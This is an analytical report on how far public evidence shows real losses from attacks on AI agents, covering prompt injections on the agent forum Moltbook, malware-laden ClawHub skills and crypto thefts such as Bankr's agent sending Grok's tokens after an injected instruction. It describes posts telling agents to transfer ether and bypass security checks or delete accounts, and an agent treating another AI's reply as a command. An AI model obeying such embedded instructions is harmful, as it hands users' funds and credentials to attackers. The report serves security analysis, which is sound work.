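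| Gautam and colleagues | 2,615,098 posts, 78 days | Text patterns for prompt injection | 9,247 (0.35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments, 9 days | Text patterns for seven attack types | 15,915 (3.3%) |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts, 17 days | Language model and expert review | 3,378 (1.48%) |
| *Form Without Function* | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments, from a 40-day collection | Resemblance to labelled posts | 179,136 (7.2%) |

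The highest share is about twenty times the lowest, though all four studies looked at the same site. The shares differ partly because the studies define an attack differently, and partly because the amount of other content kept changing. *Moltbook Risk Assessment*, an early report by two of the Archive's creators, found 506 prompt injections in 19,802 posts, or 2.6 per cent. The share over 78 days was about a seventh of that, but attackers may not have become any less active. By then almost two-thirds of all posts concerned cryptocurrency, many of them automated, which lowered the share of every other kind of post. The number of posts is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since only 1,746 accounts wrote the 9,247 posts that Gautam and colleagues flagged.

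### How many accounts were agents

Some posts on Moltbook may have come from people, although Gautam and colleagues describe the site as populated exclusively by autonomous agents. Wiz found that a person could post with a simple web request and that the site could not check whether an account belonged to an AI. Tenable's researcher registered several accounts with a home-made tool, and no one seemed to notice. On 25 February Moltbook introduced a maths puzzle to verify that posts came from AI. In the following week the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent, although Moltbook had also relaxed its rules on following other accounts.

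The evidence on who controls the accounts is contradictory. *Form Without Function* examined 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, found that 99.99 per cent of them controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and Zenity Labs ran several Moltbook identities from one place during its research. Zhang and colleagues found signs of common control, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate text, in 13.7 per cent of agents. One operation posted the same message 2,411 times under 136 names. Wiz's ratio of 88 agents to one owner covers every account registered by the end of January, many of which may never have posted.

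Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during American and European working hours, and took this as indirect evidence that people were running most of the agents interactively. The same pattern could equally come from agents running unattended on computers that people switch off at night.

*When Agents Talk* argues that its findings don't depend on which accounts are agents, because malicious text is dangerous whoever posts it. This is right for counting attempts. One of the Archive's creators says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave that way. But counting victims depends heavily on which accounts are agents, because a prompt injection can't hijack a person with a script or a program that only posts spam. If many accounts are run this way, the number of agents at risk is far lower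 than the membership figures.

### What agents did after reading

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that told an emotional story about an abusive owner and offered to share the owner's cryptocurrency key. The story seems to have been meant to draw agents to the account's other posts, which contained instructions to transfer funds. Some agents replied with warnings, one of which included a detailed analysis of the attack. According to Zenity Labs, the attempts to exploit agents were real, but nobody had verified whether any succeeded.

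Outsiders see an agent's reaction mostly through its replies. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9 per cent of the responses to attack posts as compliant and 7.5 per cent as defensive. But a compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent acted, because an agent can write that it has sent money without sending any.

A few instructions might have visible results. According to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*, the security company Permiso found agents telling others to delete their own accounts. An outsider could look for accounts that disappeared afterwards. However, 96.5 per cent of the agents in *Form Without Function* had stopped posting more than two days before its 40-day data collection ended, so an agent that obeyed would be hard to distinguish from one whose owner had lost interest.

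Zenity Labs obtained more direct evidence by publishing posts that linked to a harmless page of its own. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. These visits would not have been visible on Moltbook. Zenity Labs could count them because it controlled the page, and an attacker can track their own campaign the same way.

Internet addresses don't correspond exactly to agents, because several agents can share one address and one agent can use several. Some visitors may also have been people or search engines following a public link. The test is still good evidence that many agents acted on text they found on Moltbook, but much weaker evidence that they would have paid a stranger, because agents normally open web pages and don't need access to a wallet to do so.

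Before the live test, Zenity Labs tried posts on its own agents, which largely ignored simple prompt injections and responded more to posts that looked ordinary. The counts based on patterns may therefore include the posts least likely to work and miss successful ones that contain nothing suspicious.

Tenable's researcher had little success getting agents to run a command, and saw no sign that attackers were compromising agents in bulk. Some agents disclosed their owners' first names and hobbies. This is one of the few harms that outsiders can observe directly, because the disclosure appears in a public post. But the agent may have invented the details, or the owner may not have minded.

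Leaked passwords and keys are easier to check. *Form Without Function* searched the posts and comments in its dataset for them and tested those it could, including keys to cloud services and payment accounts. It confirmed none as valid. Some were several days old when tested, so their owners may have cancelled them. It could not test generic passwords without knowing which service they belonged to.

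### From posts to payments

AI-RADAR, a news site, reported on a Moltbook post that looked like a guide to building software for Base, a network related to Ethereum. The post ended with instructions for any agent reading it to transfer 0.1 ether to a particular address and bypass security checks. AI-RADAR credits the discovery to an unnamed researcher and doesn't mention anyone looking up the address. Zenity Labs gives no amount for the campaign it described, so this post may or may not have been part of it.

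Looking up the address would have taken a few minutes. If it had received no payments by the date of the lookup, the post had earned its author nothing there, however many agents had read it. Any payments would have been a reason to investigate further, starting with whether they arrived before or after the post.

*Form Without Function* made such a comparison on a wider scale. It extracted 12,470 distinct Ethereum addresses from Moltbook, of which 3,529 had at least one transaction on Ethereum's public ledger. The other 8,941 had none, so nobody had paid them on Ethereum when the check was made. They could still have been paid on Base, which has a separate ledger but uses the same address format.

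In its preliminary random sample, several transactions came well before the posts that mentioned them. Attributing all payments to addresses named on Moltbook to the site would therefore have included some transfers it had nothing to do with.

The check doesn't show how common such transfers were. *Form Without Function* reports a "limited correlation" but gives neither the sample size nor the number of early transactions, so the finding is hard to evaluate. The Ethereum addresses appeared 199,685 times in all, an average of 16 times each, so a payment that came before the latest mention may have followed the first one, or a comment that the collection had missed. Many people also post addresses for ordinary reasons, such as advertising a token that is already trading, where earlier transactions are expected.

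A better study would take only the posts that ask for money, find when each address first appeared, and compare payments to it before and after that date. This would narrow down the transfers that a post could have caused, but investigators would still need the senders' records. The public record of Moltbook documents a serious exposure and thousands of attempts. Outsiders' evidence of what agents did comes mainly from Zenity Labs' harmless test and the agents' written replies. Zenity Labs, Tenable and *Form Without Function* do not identify any operator who lost money because an agent obeyed a post, so there is no identified loss to measure.

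## What do counts of malicious agent add-ons show about victims?

A malicious skill is firmer evidence than a forum post, because a researcher can inspect it and see what it would do to a computer. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace, with almost no security review. In late January, attackers began uploading skills that led users to password-stealing malware, and the security company Koi named the main campaign ClawHavoc. Counts published in the first half of February range from 341 to 1,184 malicious skills, but none of them measures how many people lost something.

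### How the skills worked

According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), a typical malicious skill offered to track a cryptocurrency wallet or summarise YouTube videos. Its documentation listed another program to install first, under "Prerequisites". Windows users downloaded a password-protected ZIP archive from GitHub, which antivirus scanners could not look inside. Mac users pasted a Terminal command that downloaded Atomic Stealer (AMOS), malware that criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. AMOS copies saved passwords, browser data and files from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

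Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* classes ClawHavoc as user-triggered, since the malware arrives only if a person runs the command. A few other skills on ClawHub didn't require the user to do this. One searched the betting site Polymarket as advertised, but each search also opened a connection through which the attacker could control the computer. Another, disguised as a weather tool, sent the attacker the file where OpenClaw keeps its keys to paid AI services. Installing one of these skills was probably much more likely to lead to a compromise than installing a ClawHavoc skill, yet each counts as one malicious skill.

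### From 341 to 1,184

Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and on 1 February reported 341 as malicious, or 11.9 per cent. It attributed 335 of them to ClawHavoc. On 16 February it raised the count to 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 7.7 per cent.

The figure of 1,184 is older than the 824, so the three numbers do not show one total growing over time. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, gives the 1,184 as of 5 February. Antiy counted malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository, which includes packages ClawHub had already removed. Koi may have counted only what was on the marketplace when it scanned. Antiy may also have counted several packages where Koi counted one skill.

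Comparing counts for individual uploaders supports the first explanation. Antiy attributes 677 packages to the most active uploader, hightower6eu, and dates 354 of them to 31 January. Bitdefender's advisory gives a total of 354 for the same account, so its scan probably missed any later uploads.

Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub, which is at most about 26 per cent of all packages ever published there. After the removals, ClawHub held 3,498 skills, including 60 of the malicious packages that Antiy lists. Adding back the other 1,124 gives at least 4,622 packages ever published. Dividing 1,184 by 3,498 gives 34 per cent, but this is misleading because the 3,498 excludes most of the malicious packages.

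Bitdefender itself counted almost 900 malicious skills, nearly 20 per cent of the roughly 5,000 then on ClawHub. The same advisory elsewhere gives "more than 800" and attributes only about 300 of them to ClawHavoc. Later accounts omit these details. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats a March statement by Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20 per cent of the registry. That attributes every malicious skill to one campaign, and by mid-February 800 skills were no longer a fifth of the registry. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) puts ClawHub's size in January at under 2,000 skills and dates the release of all 1,184 malicious ones to late January. A reader who combined the two figures would conclude that more than half the marketplace was malicious. By April, Tencent was scanning nearly 50,000 skills.

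### Confirming malice by behaviour

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to different skills. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community sites that index skills on GitHub, neither of them ClawHub. A search for suspicious patterns left 4,287 candidates. The team ran each one in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and watched for warning signs such as the skill sending the fake credentials to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed by hand the 762 candidates that triggered a warning sign, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

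The 157 skills are 3.7 per cent of the candidates and 0.16 per cent of all the skills collected. Koi's 11.9 per cent is about 70 times the second figure, but the two teams studied different sites, and ClawHavoc flooded ClawHub at the very end of January, so the gap does not show that Koi exaggerated.

Liu and colleagues call 157 a lower bound. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. When they examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates by hand, 1.9 per cent were attacks that the test had missed, which implies about 80 more among all the candidates. Another 93.2 per cent contained triggers that had not gone off in that time. If every candidate with such triggers were malicious, the total would be about 4,100, but many may be harmless, since ordinary software also contains code that waits for a particular event. The team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, so any attacks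 among them are uncounted.

The sites' maintainers removed all 157 skills after the team reported them, and the paper treats this as independent validation. The evidence is fairly weak, because a site loses little by removing a skill that security researchers call malicious.

Counts depend as much on the definition of a bad skill as on the method. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of the same kind of marketplace, found 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills (1.9 per cent), while 13.4 per cent of the skills had at least one critical security issue. Critical issues can result from carelessness, so counting all of these skills as malicious would give a figure about seven times too high.

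### When scanners disagree

By 31 May ClawHub was running three scanners on its skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares their results for 67,453 skills. The team works for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, SkillSpector. VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus engines and looks mainly for known malware. A static analyser searches code and text for risky patterns. SkillSpector checks, partly with a language model, whether a skill requests too much authority or hides what it does.

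At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8 per cent of the total. Of these, 29,153 were flagged by only one scanner, which is 81.9 per cent of the flagged skills and 43.2 per cent of the total. All three scanners flagged only 468, which is 1.31 per cent of the flagged skills and 0.69 per cent of the total. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) gives "over 80%" of flagged skills and "just 0.69%" in the same sentence, which makes both look like shares of the flagged skills.

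Much of the disagreement arises because SkillSpector flags skills for being risky. It raised 26,527 of the 29,153 flags that came from only one scanner, and Koc and colleagues stress that its flags are warnings, not accusations. It gave its top risk score of 100 to a skill that openly copies meeting notes to the user's computer, although ClawHub rated the skill clean. The other two scanners also rarely agree with each other. At least one of them flagged 9,073 skills, but both flagged only 586 of these, or 6.5 per cent.

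The number of "bad" skills on ClawHub that day therefore depends on the counting rule. It is 35,600 if one scanner's flag is enough, 6,447 if two scanners must agree, and 468 if all three must. ClawHub's own final verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills.

At most 14 of the 206 skills judged malicious are among the 468 that all three scanners flagged, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206. Fifty of the 206 had no scanner flag, and ClawHub judged them on other information, such as where the skill came from. A language model made nearly all these verdicts, and Koc and colleagues do not treat them as established truth. One of the 206 helps agents get past the checks that websites use to block bots, so its likely victims are the websites, not the person who installs it.

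A fairly accurate scanner can still greatly overcount malicious skills when they are rare. Suppose that 206 of the 67,453 skills are malicious, and that a scanner catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag about 185 malicious skills and 672 harmless ones. The total of 857 is over four times the true number, and nearly four in five of the flagged skills are harmless. A stricter scanner would raise fewer false alarms, but *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that off-the-shelf scanners achieved this only by missing far more malicious skills.

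| Count | Date (2026) | Skills examined | Called malicious | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | 98,380 on two other sites | 157 | 0.16% | Behaviour when run, then review by hand |
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% | Audit, with each finding checked by a researcher |
| Antiy | 5 February | ClawHub's history, including removed packages | 1,184 | At most about 26% | Antiy's own analysis |
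| Bitdefender | Early February | About 5,000 on ClawHub | Almost 900 | Nearly 20% | Automated scan |
| Koi, updated | 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% | Continued scanning |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 | 0.3% | ClawHub's automated verdict |

The early counts could still be right even though the share in the last row is low. Koc and colleagues included only the latest public version of each skill, and ClawHub had removed most of the ClawHavoc skills months earlier.

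### One campaign under a thousand names

Even a perfect count of malicious skills would mostly measure how often attackers uploaded them. Two accounts published 1,067 (90 per cent) of the 1,184 malicious packages that Antiy counted. Bitdefender saw one of these accounts submit a new skill every few minutes, which suggests that it used a script. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3 per cent used the fake-prerequisite trick. It concludes that malicious skills found in the wild reflect a few large campaigns.

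Copies also inflate counts drawn from several sources. Wang and colleagues combined 8,414 records of malicious skills, and 7,539 remained after they removed duplicates. Grouping skills with a similar structure left 4,588 families, a little over half the original number of records.

Incident catalogues produce much lower counts. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6845* files the malicious skills as a single incident, and Kumar and colleagues give a campaign one record however many files or victims it has. The same wave of attacks can therefore appear as one incident or 1,184 packages, and neither count depends on how many people the malware robs. An attacker who publishes a wallet tracker under 24 names may only split the same few users among them, while one popular skill could reach thousands.

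A count of malicious skills also misses attacks that use the marketplace in other ways. PolySwarm, a malware-scanning company, reports that comments on ClawHub disguised as troubleshooting advice later sent users to the same malware. Someone who followed that advice could have had every password on the machine stolen without installing a malicious skill.

### Why downloads are a poor substitute

Download counts seem to be a closer measure of victims than package counts. Antiy reports that the 60 malicious packages still on ClawHub had 14,285 downloads in total, an average of 238 each, but does not say who or what downloaded them.

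Some of the downloads may have been automatic. Koi and Tencent each scanned the whole marketplace, and VirusTotal (2026) had analysed more than 3,016 skills by early February. Every scan needs a copy of the files, and a public counter may count scanners' downloads together with users'. The attackers also have a reason to download their own skills, because a high number makes a skill look trustworthy. One person may download the same skill several times, for a second computer or a new version. But the counter would miss anyone who copied the files from another site.

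A genuine user may download a skill and never use it. ClawHavoc also required the user to follow the fake installation steps. Antiy argues that technically skilled people are especially at risk because they are used to installing extra components for AI tools, while a novice might not manage to open the Terminal. This is plausible, but Antiy offers no data on how many people completed the steps. Even when the malware ran, security software might have stopped it, or the computer might have held no wallet or password worth stealing.

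The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose half of the 14,285 downloads came from separate people, a fifth of those people ran the command, the malware worked on half of their computers, and a quarter of those computers held something valuable. That gives about 180 victims. If the proportions were instead a tenth, a twentieth, a fifth and a fifth, there would be about three. The published figures give no reason to prefer either set of guesses.

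Counts from later stages of the attack would help estimate the number of victims. The Windows malware was on GitHub, which counts downloads of release files, and those downloads would come mostly from people who had followed the fake instructions and from researchers. Records from the server that received the stolen data would be more useful still. Antiy found the same server address in the configuration of several AMOS samples, so that server's records could show how many machines had sent data, if police ever seized them. Meanwhile, a company can search its own network logs for connections to that address.

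### Evidence from the victims' side

Security software on a user's computer can record what ran. An alert can mean that the software blocked a malicious file and prevented a loss, or that it found the file already running, possibly days after passwords were stolen.

Bitdefender has records of this kind from its business customers, but the "hundreds of detected cases" in its *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* (2026) are corporate machines on which OpenClaw itself was found, not infections. Bitdefender also tested its products against the malicious skills, which shows that the products can recognise the malware but not that any customer had it.

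According to the title of the AI Incident Database's entry, which is based on that Bitdefender article, the skills "reportedly" delivered AMOS and exfiltrated credentials. The article supports this as a description of what the skills do when they run. Trend Micro separately confirmed skills carrying AMOS, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, so there is little doubt about the malware. But Bitdefender's article identifies no victim, and its account of users who notice nothing until their money is gone describes what an attacker could do.

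Antivirus alerts would undercount infections. Antiy lists a VirusTotal result in which only 26 of 65 engines recognised one of the AMOS files. Some skills might not set off any alert. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes one that sent an agent's queries through a server the attacker controlled, exposing any session tokens they contained. The theft happens on that server, so the user's machine may show nothing unusual.

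Zheng and colleagues cite an endpoint product, OneSEC, that detected traces of malicious code having run. Those traces come from a different attack, in which someone stole the publishing credentials for Axios, a widely used software library, and released a malicious version. The attack affected some OpenClaw installations, but Zheng and colleagues don't say how many machines. Ou and colleagues cite a summary by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, of a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. This is evidence of successful attacks, but Ou and colleagues don't give a count either.

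Criminals often sell stolen passwords, so researchers could also look for victims' passwords on the market. Neither Koi nor Bitdefender reports finding credentials from ClawHavoc for sale. Any they found would be hard to trace to ClawHavoc, because many criminals rent AMOS and spread it in other ways. A stolen bundle that included OpenClaw's own configuration file would show that the victim used OpenClaw, but not that a skill had led to the theft.

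The clearest count of affected machines comes from a research demonstration, recorded as AIR-2026-0018 in Kumar and colleagues' registry, in which attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. Unlike a download count, this figure includes only users whose machines ran the code. The paper's one-line summary does not name the platform or the researchers, so it cannot support a claim about ClawHub, and it gives no download count to compare with the 16. It also mentions no theft, so although the 16 users suffered a real intrusion, there is no sign that they lost money.

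### Installations open to the internet

A figure of 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet often appears beside the skill counts. ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw Security Crisis Deepens* (2026), a web article, has it in the headline and says the security-rating companies SecurityScorecard and Bitsight confirmed the scale. Samer's *Bitdefender*, a short blog post, attributes it to Bitdefender's advisory, which explains how to find exposed installations but does not include this total. The figure may be right, but neither article is good evidence for it.

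A scanner finds these installations by contacting many internet addresses, usually on OpenClaw's default network port, and checking whether each responds the way OpenClaw does. A response shows that a stranger can reach the program, but not that a stranger can log in or has done so. The total may include test machines and traps that researchers set for attackers, and may count a computer twice if its address changes between scans.

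Zheng and colleagues cite a smaller but more serious finding by the security journalist Brian Krebs. In March 2026 he reported that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the public and leaking complete configuration files, including keys to other services. Anyone who found a panel could have used its keys immediately. Like Moltbook's open database, this is an exposure, not evidence of misuse.

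The number of victims could also exceed the number of exposed installations. Zheng and colleagues describe a flaw in earlier versions of OpenClaw that let an attacker take over an installation when its user clicked a malicious link. Because the user's click starts the attack, the attack could presumably reach computers that internet scans would miss. They present the flaw as an example of an actual security incident but name no victims.

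## When does a blockchain record show the loss itself?

A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions, with identical copies on many computers. Unlike posts and download counts, it can record the transfer that emptied a victim's wallet. An entry is evidence of a loss only if somebody establishes, from information outside the ledger, that the sending address belonged to the victim and that the victim had not agreed to the transfer.

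Bankr, a service whose AI agent trades and sends tokens on users' plain-language instructions, suffered two thefts in May 2026. Anyone could look up the transfers, but published totals for the later theft range from $150,000 to $440,000, and its cause is still in doubt.

### What an entry contains

A blockchain entry typically gives the address that sent the money, the address that received it, the token, the amount and the time. An address is a string of characters with no name attached. The sender must sign the transfer with the sending address's private key, a long secret number, and the network accepts any correct signature. The entry therefore looks the same whether the owner signed, a thief signed with a stolen key, or an agent signed because a stranger told it to.

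Thieves can sometimes get a key without contacting the victim. Fortune (2026) describes thefts from people who used Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin keys. The device had generated recovery phrases using a shortcut that followed patterns. Attackers ran the same process on their own computers to guess many phrases, then took the money from the wallets those phrases unlocked. The network processed the thefts as ordinary payments.

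Even when everyone agrees that a transfer was theft, the blockchain entry doesn't show how it happened. In March 2025, about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, left a wallet belonging to AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. According to the OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), the attacker had gained unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard, and malicious prompts then triggered the transfer. Different catalogues could reasonably file this as a break-in or as an attack through prompts, and the blockchain entry would fit either classification.

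Investigators can learn more by tracing money from an address they know a victim owned to the address that received it, then looking for other wallets that paid the same recipient. After a $2.4 million theft from users of SecondFi, a wallet service for the Cardano blockchain, the company identified two attacker wallets. One had drained 171 wallets and the other 203, according to The Block's *SecondFi maps recovery path after $2.4 million Cardano wallet exploit* (2026), and the company was monitoring an address that held about 4 million ADA, Cardano's currency.

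This is a far better count of victims than anyone has for ClawHub, although one person may own several wallets. It doesn't show how the thief got in. SecondFi blamed a flaw in its wallet-generation software, while Tibane Labs, which is developing its own wallet, published a competing explanation.

### The Grok theft

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. According to Privy, which supplies Bankr's wallets, Grok responded to a question about tokens by having Bankr launch one called DebtReliefBot (DRB). Because Grok had created the token, its wallet earned a share of the trading fees.

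On 7 March 2025 a user stole about 4 ether of those fees from the wallet by persuading Grok to send it, according to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news site. Bankr responded by making its agent ignore Grok. The wallet then collected more than $600,000 in further fees.

By May 2026 that protection was gone. Bankr's founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said the company had failed to carry it over when it rewrote the agent. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack. The attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok publicly replied with a translation that tagged Bankr's account, @bankrbot, and asked it to send the tokens. Bankr's agent treated the reply as a command and reported on 4 May that it had sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address.

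The main cause is about as well established as it can be without the logs. The ledger shows the transfer, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's statement that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the instruction. The statement is more credible because Bankr was in a position to know and was admitting its own mistake. The use of Morse code is less certain because the attacker deleted the post and CryptoSlate could not examine it.

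Accounts also differ about how Grok's wallet got a Bankr Club membership token, which apparently allowed the wallet to make large transfers. BeInCrypto and John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* report that the attacker gave the wallet the token. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it already there. This should be easy to settle, since the ledger records who sent the token and when. Only Bankr can confirm what the token unlocked, because that depends on Bankr's software.

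It is unclear who lost the money. Bankr says that it holds no keys to the wallet, which is controlled by whoever controls Grok's X account. But Bankr's founder also said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The people who negotiated over the money were from the DRB community, not from either company, and the community's own holdings had lost value when the token's price fell.

### The theft from 14 wallets

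On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It suspended transactions and promised to reimburse "any and all lost funds". Bitcoinist reprinted the announcement and added that nobody had confirmed the total loss.

The usual explanation is that the attacker again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's agent. Yu Xian, co-founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, presented this explanation as @bankrbot's own reply, which he quoted in a post reprinted by the cryptocurrency site The Merkle. He added that the attack seems to have been aimed at Grok and Bankrbot. Yellow's *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* and Bitcoinist both attribute the explanation to Yu Xian himself, which makes it look like an independent expert finding.

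At least in that post, therefore, SlowMist was repeating Bankr's explanation. It is also doubtful whether the explanation had Bankr's authority. Bankr makes announcements through @bankrbot, but its agent also uses the account to answer anyone who writes to it. The reply may have been an automatic answer from a language model, which can produce a confident explanation of an event it knows little about.

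The explanation also doesn't account for the 14 other wallets. If each X account controls its own wallet, as Bankr said after the Grok theft, then tricking Grok should move only Grok's money. Reaching the other wallets would require some further flaw, and the reply doesn't identify one.

The main alternative explanation is stolen keys. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bitcoinist took this as a sign that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. The thief took Allred's ether but left his memecoins, tokens that trade mainly on jokes and publicity. QuillAudits (2026), a company that checks blockchain software, lists Bankr among the month's losses from compromised keys.

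Bankr's advice to the victims also suggests that their keys were stolen. It told them to abandon their wallets, create new ones with a fresh recovery phrase on a clean device, and check for malware. Owners need to replace a wallet if a thief has its key, because they can't cancel the key. Even changing the device's PIN leaves a leaked key working, as a reader points out in a comment on Schneier's *South Korean Police Accidentally Post Cryptocurrency Wallet Password*. If an agent has merely obeyed a bad instruction, the key is still secret and the owner doesn't need a new wallet.

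This evidence is inconclusive, because Bankr may have been giving cautious advice before it knew the cause, and QuillAudits' summary gives a category but no evidence for it. Stolen keys fit the known facts somewhat better than a second trick on Grok, but a careful cataloguer would mark the cause as unconfirmed.

Some reports hide this uncertainty by merging the two thefts. The Merkle, for example, attributes the theft from 14 wallets to the Morse code used in the Grok theft two weeks earlier, so its readers would conclude that prompt injection caused both losses. It also calls the 14 "internal wallets", which implies that Bankr lost its own money, although Yu Xian's post describes them as users' wallets.

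### Gross loss, net loss and the price of a token

Gross loss is the value of everything the thief took, at the time of the theft. Net loss is gross loss minus anything recovered. For the Grok theft, published gross figures run from $150,000 to $200,000, though sources agree that 3 billion tokens moved. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives that whole range. BeInCrypto has published two figures, $150,000 and $174,000.

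The totals differ because whoever calculates them has to choose a price for DRB. The market price is the price of recent trades, which may have been small. Selling 3 billion tokens at once pushes the price down, so the seller gets less than the market price for most of them. BeInCrypto reports that the thief quickly moved the tokens to another wallet and sold them. ThreatCluster, a site that aggregates security news, reports that the price of DRB temporarily fell by 40 per cent.

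The fall in price gives a rough idea of what the thief received. On many cryptocurrency exchanges, traders buy from and sell to a pool of two currencies, and a formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose the pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, so the price is *y/x*. After the thief sells *n* tokens, the pool holds *x + n* tokens and *xy/(x + n)* dollars, so the thief has received *ny/(x + n)* dollars. This is *x/(x + n)* times the tokens' value at the old price, *ny/x*.

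The new price is the old price multiplied by the square of that fraction. If the price fell to 60 per cent of its old level, the fraction is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. Tokens with a market value of $174,000 would have brought in about $135,000. Other holders may have been selling at the same time, in which case the thief's sale caused only part of the fall and this estimate is inaccurate.

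Bankr's founder said that 80 per cent of the funds had come back. This could mean 80 per cent of the tokens, which the thief would have had to buy back, or 80 per cent of the money from the sale. The net loss is nearly twice as large under one reading as under the other.

| Measure of the Grok theft | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gross loss at market price | 3 billion DRB at $0.000058 | $174,000 |
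| Estimated proceeds of the sale | $174,000 × 0.775 | $135,000 |
| Net loss if 80% of the tokens came back | 20% of $174,000 | $35,000 |
| Net loss if 80% of the proceeds came back | $174,000 less 80% of $135,000 | $66,000 |

A headline could truthfully give $174,000 and a later article $35,000 for the same event. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the thief was keeping the rest as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called this outright theft and said the thief had offered to return the 80 per cent only after the community obtained his personal details. The remainder still counts as a net loss unless the owner freely agreed to pay it as a bounty.

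Reports disagree on the total lost from the 14 wallets. The Merkle estimates at least $170,000. Yellow's headline gives $150,000 for all the wallets, but Bitcoinist reports that some users lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. If one wallet lost $150,000 and the total was $170,000, the other 13 lost about $1,500 each on average. The $150,000 total may be the largest single loss, misreported as the loss from all the wallets.

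The $440,000 figure comes instead from three addresses that Yu Xian linked to the attacker, which together held about that much. ThreatCluster's *Kucoin Bankr Wallets Compromised in Social Engineering Attack, $440,000 Stolen* reports this balance as the loss. But the victims could have lost much less if the addresses also held the attacker's own money or the proceeds of other thefts, or more if he had already moved some of the money elsewhere. To measure the loss from these addresses, someone has to trace which deposits came from the 14 wallets.

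Reimbursement changes who bears the loss without reducing the total. If Bankr repaid $170,000, the wallets' owners would have lost nothing and Bankr would have lost $170,000. Adding the thefts to the repayments would count the same loss twice, giving $340,000. The Cryptonomist's *Bankr wallet exploit hits 14 wallets* (2026) reports that Bankr pledged to reimburse losses totalling $150,000, but Bankr promised full repayment in its announcement without naming a sum. That promise doesn't show that Bankr paid, though the ledger could help confirm payment if Bankr said which addresses it had paid.

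Choosing the wrong price can cause much larger errors when a thief creates new tokens. On 19 May someone obtained an administrator's key at Echo Protocol and minted a large amount of eBTC, a token meant to be worth as much as bitcoin. The blockchain security company BlockSec put the loss at about $76.7 million by counting each new token at its intended value. QuillAudits lists a loss of $821,000 for Echo Bridge, apparently the same event. BlockSec's figure is 93 times as high, presumably because the thief could exchange only a few of the tokens for anything of value.

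Halborn, which also audits blockchain software, says all May thefts above $1 million totalled about $68.44 million, which is less than BlockSec's figure for Echo alone. Halborn must have left out the Echo theft or valued it much lower. The Merkle describes Echo as another AI-enabled platform and its theft as similar to Bankr's, but BlockSec's finding of a stolen administrator key does not support that description.

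### Leaked keys and worthless tokens

Owockibot, an agent for experimenting with ways to fund public projects, lost money without anyone tricking it. In early February 2026 it accidentally published the private keys to its wallet in several places, including a GitHub code repository, according to a profile by Kryll, a cryptocurrency trading platform. About $2,100 disappeared, and the price of the agent's token crashed. The crash was also a loss to the token's holders, possibly larger than the theft, but the thief didn't receive that money.

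Once a key is public, the ledger does little to identify the thief, because anyone who read the repository could have signed the transfer. The signer could also have been a program. Protos' *Mempool bots battle over compromised BTC* describes bots that watch for deposits to bitcoin addresses with known keys and race to take the money. In November 2025, someone sent $70,000 to an address whose key was easy to derive, and the bots immediately tried to take it.

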